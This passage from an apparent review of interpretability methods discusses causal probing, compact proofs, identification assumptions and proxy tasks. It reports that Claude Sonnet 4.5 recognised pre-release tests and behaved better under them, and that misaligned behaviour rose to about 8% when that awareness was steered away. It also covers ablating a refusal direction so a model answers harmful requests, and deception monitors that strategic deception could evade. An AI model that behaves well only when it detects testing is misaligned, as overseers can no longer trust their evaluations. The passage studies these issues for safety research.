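A new currency symbol or a typo changes the background of a problem but not its solution. This is close to the case that the principle of direct causes covers, so the ten shifts suit the method well. They are still a meaningful test, since confidence and ordinary probes did much worse on most of the same prompts. But they do not show how well the method would work when the proposed algorithm no longer applies.

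The DoubleIO prompts for GPT-2 are a case of this kind, because the variable has no correct value when both names are repeated, yet the model usually gives the right name. Counterfactual simulation might score these prompts low and predict errors that the model does not make. In general, it cannot recognise when a model uses a different but equally good method. Such false alarms may be tolerable when screening answers before a human checks them, but they would be a bigger problem for a claim about how the model works.

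The balanced test sets also make the results look more useful than they might be in practice. If a model is wrong on only 3% of prompts, most of the answers a good detector flags can still be right.

### Program code in other languages

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tried the same methods on program code. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and judged whether each one was correct, answering "Yes" or "No". The task was to predict whether this verdict was right. Campos and colleagues trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on that language and the other two. The table shows the average AUROC.

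| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, other languages | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on all activations in a layer | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, performance dropped much less with the causal methods than with the ordinary probe when the language changed. Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). Random subspaces of the same size did no better than the ordinary probe, so the improvement did not come merely from using fewer dimensions. For gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly outperformed the best alternative.

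The advantage was also unreliable when the kind of programming problem changed. When trained on competition problems and tested on practical tasks, both causal methods scored below 0.5 for Qwen3-Coder. With the training and test sets swapped, they scored 0.680 and 0.695, about the same as the model's confidence. Changing the kind of problem is a harder shift than changing a currency symbol, since judging a practical program may require different knowledge.

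The methods partly detected how difficult each problem was. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62 on new languages. The causal methods were better at identifying problems on which the model's judgments were unreliable, but no better at identifying its mistakes on a given problem.

In the experiment, some subspaces controlled the model's verdict without predicting its errors. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the learned subspace changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but value probing in those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than with random subspaces. Layers with a lower IIA, between 0.54 and 0.64, scored up to 0.68. The proposed algorithm has one variable, the model's assessment of the program, which determines the verdict. A subspace can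 control that verdict without encoding whether it is well founded.

### Predictions without a causal role

Attention patterns can also predict behaviour on new inputs even when they don't cause it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets was valid. The training data fitted two rules. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the first rule, because it has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested.

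Some models had attention heads that tracked where a familiar sequence broke the nesting rule, and these models were much more likely to apply the rule to new sequences. Li and colleagues removed this attention pattern by making all heads attend equally to every earlier position. Models with heads that always attended to the violations got worse at applying the rule, as expected. Models with another, more common type of head got better at it, so the pattern had made them less likely to apply the rule even though its presence predicted that they would.

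This prediction relies on a correlation across hundreds of models trained in similar ways, and could fail with a different architecture or training method. It also concerns which rule a model will follow, whereas Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are wrong. Still, it is a counterexample to the idea that only causal features can forecast behaviour on new inputs. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted which rule a model would follow, even though removing the pattern left the models' behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged.

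The experiment also shows that testing a component on familiar inputs can reveal little about its role. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A few single-layer models followed a third rule on the new sequences, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this rule on familiar sequences, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones.

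Interpretability tools that describe activations without testing a causal variable have done poorly at a related task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, such as a sparse autoencoder, but none of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The agents had no tool like counterfactual simulation, so the result does not contradict Huang and colleagues, but it suggests that their success depended on having a specific causal variable to test.

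### Proofs that cover every possible input

All of these experiments test a sample of new inputs. For a small enough network, researchers can instead use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights.

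The explanation is that the head's attention to a number more than triples for each increase of 1 in that number, and the head copies whatever it attends to. Accuracy averaged 99.92% over 151 trained models.

A proof here consists of a short mathematical argument and a computation on the network's weights. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the result of the computation cannot exceed the true accuracy. The simplest computation runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million), which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

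Understanding the network allows a shorter computation. For example, because of how attention mixes information, the network must answer (5, 20, 63, 12) correctly if it correctly answers all the simpler inputs that use the same largest number (63), the same last number (12) and at most one of the others, such as (5, 5, 63, 12) and (20, 20, 63, 12). The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and assume that everything the explanation leaves out does the greatest possible harm.

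| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking combinations of three, with a better way of adding bounds | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the better way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they bound a sum. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 5y and −5y, where y is 0 or 1. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −5, because the first part is lowest when y is 0 and the second when y is 1. The better method moves what the two parts share into one term before taking the minimum. Knowing which parts vary together doubles the accuracy the researchers can prove with about the same amount of computation.

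A tight bound alone is not evidence of understanding, since running every input gives the tightest bound possible. Gross and colleagues therefore consider how tight a bound is relative to the length of its proof. Among proofs that assume attention depends only on a number's size, the bounds were generally tighter for networks that came closer to meeting that assumption. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, which two later papers have also used, as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network, regardless of how researchers found it.

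These proofs start from the weights, so they don't require choosing between explanations that fit the same activations. If an explanation is wrong, the bound is still valid but will probably be loose. The bound assumes that every input occurs equally often, so a user whose inputs occur with different frequencies would have to recalculate it.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that small errors add up. If 30 unexplained terms are each 0.1 or −0.1 at random, their sum is typically around 0.5, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for 3. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a single attention head. When they simplified each of its weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

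There are also too many inputs to check. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, even checking only combinations of three tokens would mean more than 100 trillion cases, and this shortcut was proved only for a network with a single attention layer. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically combine. These estimates might work for larger models, but they would no longer guarantee the network's accuracy.

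## The proposal that papers state their identification assumptions

The accuracy bounds that Gross and colleagues proved for small transformers hold for a stated set of inputs, each with a stated frequency. Claims about larger models rarely come with such clear limits. In a 2026 position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose that researchers state these limits, as economists do when they claim to have measured a causal effect. Lin and Liu propose the same in another position paper from that year.

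### What researchers would have to write

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the estimand, the class of interventions and the equivalence class. In a study that adds a vector v to a model's activations, the estimand might be the average change in the refusal rate over a set of prompts, and the interventions might be adding αv at layer 12 for α between 0 and 4. The equivalence class would then include every other direction that changes the refusal rate by the same amount on those prompts. In a checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask which alternatives the researcher hasn't ruled out and where the claim stops applying.

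Lin and Liu concentrate on causal claims. They want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making one and what strategy supports it. In a numbered section of the main text, authors would list their assumptions, give reasons for believing them, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. In the abstract of their own paper, Lin and Liu ask authors to stress-test at least one assumption. Their detailed protocol covers every core assumption, but authors can meet it without a new experiment by describing what finding would count against each one.

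The table lists the assumptions they attach to four methods, and why the usual evidence doesn't test them.

| Method | Assumptions behind a causal claim | Usual evidence | Why this isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The circuit includes every causal pathway; the patch activates no dormant ones; the output score captures the behaviour | The patch changes the output score | The effect can travel through a dormant or parallel pathway |
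| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary recovers the model's own features; no feature splits into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; none that matter are missing | Steering a feature changes behaviour | Another dictionary could contain different features that also work |
| Causal abstraction | The match between activations and variables survives intervention; the search finds a real match and not an artefact | High interchange intervention accuracy | The search can create the match itself |
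| Probing with ablation | A few neurons or a small subspace hold the concept; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept | The effect of the ablation, or its absence | Ablation may have no effect because the concept is spread more widely |

Several of these assumptions have already failed in experiments. For example, the patch in GPT-2's ninth-layer MLP relied on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A stated assumption can still be false, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate. They also exempt papers that avoid causal language, so an author could escape the requirement by choosing vaguer verbs.

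### How well current papers do

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and classified each claim's method and wording separately by Pearl's levels. For example, activation patching counts as intervention, while "the circuit" counts as a counterfactual claim because it suggests that no other circuit would work. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the claims (95% interval 44% to 63%). The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the mismatch.

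Language models classified the claims, and their answers varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main figure in an interactive session with human oversight, but the same model gave 41.9% when run automatically with a fixed prompt. Across the seven models that rated every claim this way, the rate ranged from 34% to 66%. Agreement about the level of the wording also fell below a threshold the researchers had set in advance.

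The survey's rules classify claims by their literal wording, so "encodes" and "may encode" both count as counterfactual claims, even if the author only means that a probe can read the information. Yet the checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A probing study that uses the word would pass the checklist, but its claim would be rated two levels too high in the survey. Joshi and colleagues say the survey measures how easily readers could take a claim too strongly, and they warn against using it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

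Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, which one person coded. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. The coder judged that five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true.

Two people coded a larger sample of 30 papers and again found no such section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find a section in the main text, and the smaller sample is better evidence. The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may have been unclear, or the abstracts may have been too short to judge.

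A paper may also have addressed the problem without including such a section. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in the name-prediction circuit. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and reported the sets they found. Lin and Liu nevertheless write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways in the circuit. A numbered list would have made Wang and colleagues' test easier to find.

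### "This direction is the model's refusal mechanism"

Both proposals are easiest to judge by applying them to a single claim. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the activations mediates refusal in language models. Suppose a researcher finds such a direction in a new model and calls it "the model's refusal mechanism". The table shows which claims different kinds of evidence would support.

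| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The activation along the direction predicts refusals | Refusal is readable from this layer on prompts like these |
| Adding the direction makes the model refuse more often | This is one way to increase refusals on these prompts, at the strengths tested |
| Removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests | This removal reduces refusals on these prompts, possibly by disturbing something else |
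| Both interventions work in other languages and on new jailbreaks | The effects extend to those conditions |

None of this justifies the phrase "the refusal mechanism". "The" is unsupported because other directions might work as well. "Refusal" may be wrong too, since the vector could also make the model more formal or more cautious. "Mechanism" is a claim about how the unmodified model reaches its refusals, and needs evidence about which components write to the direction and which read from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between measuring the effect of changing a component and locating a mechanism there. The effect has a single correct value, because the researcher knows both the model and the intervention. But it doesn't show that the mechanism is located in that component, because several pathways may each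 be sufficient.

The first three kinds of evidence can support a longer claim, such as this: "On 500 English requests for harmful information, adding this direction at layer 12 raised the refusal rate, and removing it lowered the rate. We did not test other languages, or whether other directions have the same effect."

Even this version reports only averages. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 prompts, and 60 after the researcher adds the vector. The vector may have turned 50 answers into refusals, or it may have turned 55 answers into refusals and 5 refusals into answers. The average effect is 50 percentage points in both cases, but someone who wants to use the vector as a safeguard would care a great deal about those five prompts.

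Joshi and colleagues cite work by Daniel Tan and colleagues as an example of a direction that a probe reads accurately but that doesn't reliably steer behaviour. They also cite evidence that the strength of a steering vector's effect can be miscalibrated on unfamiliar data. In Jayabahu's experiments, a direction that ranked the truth perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 lies truthful. A paper about a refusal direction should therefore report how many responses changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way, separately for each kind of prompt.

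### Rerunning the same prompt

To count those changes, a researcher needs to know what the model would have done on each prompt without the vector. The researcher can find out by rerunning the same prompt without it, reusing the same random numbers if the model chooses its words at random. Joshi and colleagues describe such counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, which is too pessimistic for activations because these reruns are possible.

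Joshi and colleagues reply that a claim of necessity needs a model of what stays fixed. That is fair, but a researcher can meet this demand by stating the question more exactly. In the small network where unit c backs up unit a, setting a to 0 leaves the output unchanged if c can respond, but lowers the output to 0 if c keeps its original value. These are correct answers to two different questions about the same run, and anyone can compute both.

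The paper's coding rules seem to allow this. They count a patch on a particular prompt as counterfactual evidence, although another appendix describes most counterfactual claims in interpretability as claims about interventions.

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether a neural network counts as a causal model at all, because structural causal models require random background factors and a network's computations are deterministic. Méloux and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the prompts, which vary at random, as the background factors and the network's layers as the functions that determine everything else.

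The doubts of Joshi and colleagues apply better to claims about concepts, which researchers can't settle by rerunning the model until they know which activations to change. The doubts also apply to inputs that nobody has tried. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples", which differs from the term's meaning in Pearl's hierarchy. Rerunning an old prompt doesn't show how the model will respond to a new jailbreak. Researchers can test a prediction about the jailbreak once they have it, but people who rely on the explanation may need to know earlier.

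### Comparing findings with random networks

A more basic question is whether a method would have reported a result even if there was nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

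Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical test against this kind of error. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

They tried this on BERT, an older language model, with linear probes that predict whether a film review is positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 20 random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places passed only in the final layers. The random networks in that comparison kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured what the later layers had added.

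Even a random network gives a probe different activations for different words, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned anything. The sentiment result therefore leaves open whether BERT has learned something about sentiment.

Twenty random copies are also rather few, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing 12 layers also raises the chance of a false positive, as in the salmon study. The simplest correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 copies.

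The right comparison depends on the claim. A network with random weights can't be used to test a refusal direction, because it never refuses anything. A better control is to shuffle the labels, which Méloux and colleagues also suggest, or to add random vectors of the same length. Méloux and colleagues call passing such tests "a very low bar". A probe that detects a proxy for truth would pass easily, because the trained network has learned the proxy.

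### Success on a well-chosen task

Some researchers think explanations should be judged mainly by their usefulness. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues recommend evaluating interpretability with proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a goal that researchers cannot yet test directly.

One of their examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% on existing tests, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. Nobody could fully explain how the model recognised tests, but when Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%.

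The 8% is hard to interpret as an estimate of the rate without any awareness. The vector removed only part of the awareness, so that rate might be higher, but the vector might also have caused some of the bad behaviour itself, as Nanda and colleagues mention. The auditors mainly needed to know whether to trust the 0%, and they should not have trusted it unless side effects explained the whole increase. Marschak's maxim would support limiting the analysis to that question.

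Nanda and colleagues also cite their own experience. They spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, and say they learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful until they tried them on tasks such as classifying unfamiliar prompts, where the autoencoders did poorly. The task can also be to explain the model. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Success there is good evidence of understanding, because the researchers who trained the model know the right answer.

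Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. For example, the probe trained on allies was perfect on new allies but wrong about almost every rival. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

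Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that identification theory makes failures like those of the sparse autoencoder classifiers predictable. Researchers found those failures by running the tasks. Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to show that the theory can predict such failures in advance.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response to the pragmatic proposal, criticizes the proposal for not explaining how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking its goal. Nanda and colleagues do recommend that researchers try to break their own results and test them on other distributions. But researchers can't test every distribution, and a list of rival explanations helps them choose. For example, if a probe might be detecting obedience, the next test should include true answers that disobey an instruction.

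Success on tasks is a reasonable standard when people can see failures and correct them. It is much weaker support for a deception monitor intended for future models, because the monitor could fail without anyone noticing and nobody can test it on those models today.

### Who chooses the variables

A refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Suppose steering raises the number of outright refusals from 20 to 60 in 100 replies and lowers the number of evasive replies from 40 to 20. If only outright refusals count, steering raised the refusal rate by 40 percentage points. If evasive replies count too, it raised the rate by 20 points, from 60% to 80%.

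*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* makes a general argument about choices like this. Causal inference starts from a set of variables and cannot supply or validate them, so naming an estimand does not remove the judgement the researcher has already used in choosing them. The essay cites the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's point that "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change. "This attention head causes the model to be truthful" has the same problem. Automatic methods also depend on judgement, since somebody has to choose the data and the constraints and then decide whether the results look right.

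The essay recommends describing each variable in ordinary language, having a language model apply the description, and checking by hand whether the labels match what the researcher meant. The researcher should then publish the labelling procedure as well as the code. A reader who disagrees about which replies count as evasive could inspect a hundred examples and revise the definition.

Changing a variable can be as hard as labelling it. The essay's author helped to develop RATE, a method for measuring how a quality such as helpfulness affects a text's score from a reward model, which grades outputs during training. When a language model rewrites the text to remove that quality, it also changes other things, such as style. RATE therefore rewrites the text a second time to restore the quality, and uses the two rewrites to correct for the unwanted changes.

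The argument is right that researchers choose their questions, but this leaves less room for opinion about the answers than the essay's title suggests. Méloux and colleagues express this as a formula. The researcher chooses a distribution of questions q about the network, a set of allowed explanations e, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error,

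L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)].

The first two-unit network outputs a, and the explanations have the form w·a + (1 − w)·b. If every question is about ordinary runs, where a = b, the error is zero for any w. Suppose the researcher instead makes a tenth of the questions about setting b to 0 on an input of 1. The correct answer to these is 1, which is determined by the network and not by the researcher, while the explanation's answer is w. With squared error, L is then 0.1·(1 − w)², which is zero only when w = 1.

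Experiments can also show that a variable was badly chosen. If weight loss from exercise and weight loss from illness have different effects on survival, "obesity" is too coarse for the question. Researchers can test "refusal" similarly. A model may decline some requests because they are dangerous and others because it lacks the information. If removing a direction stops the first kind of refusal but not the second, a single "refusal" variable will give wrong predictions, even if people labelled the replies carefully.
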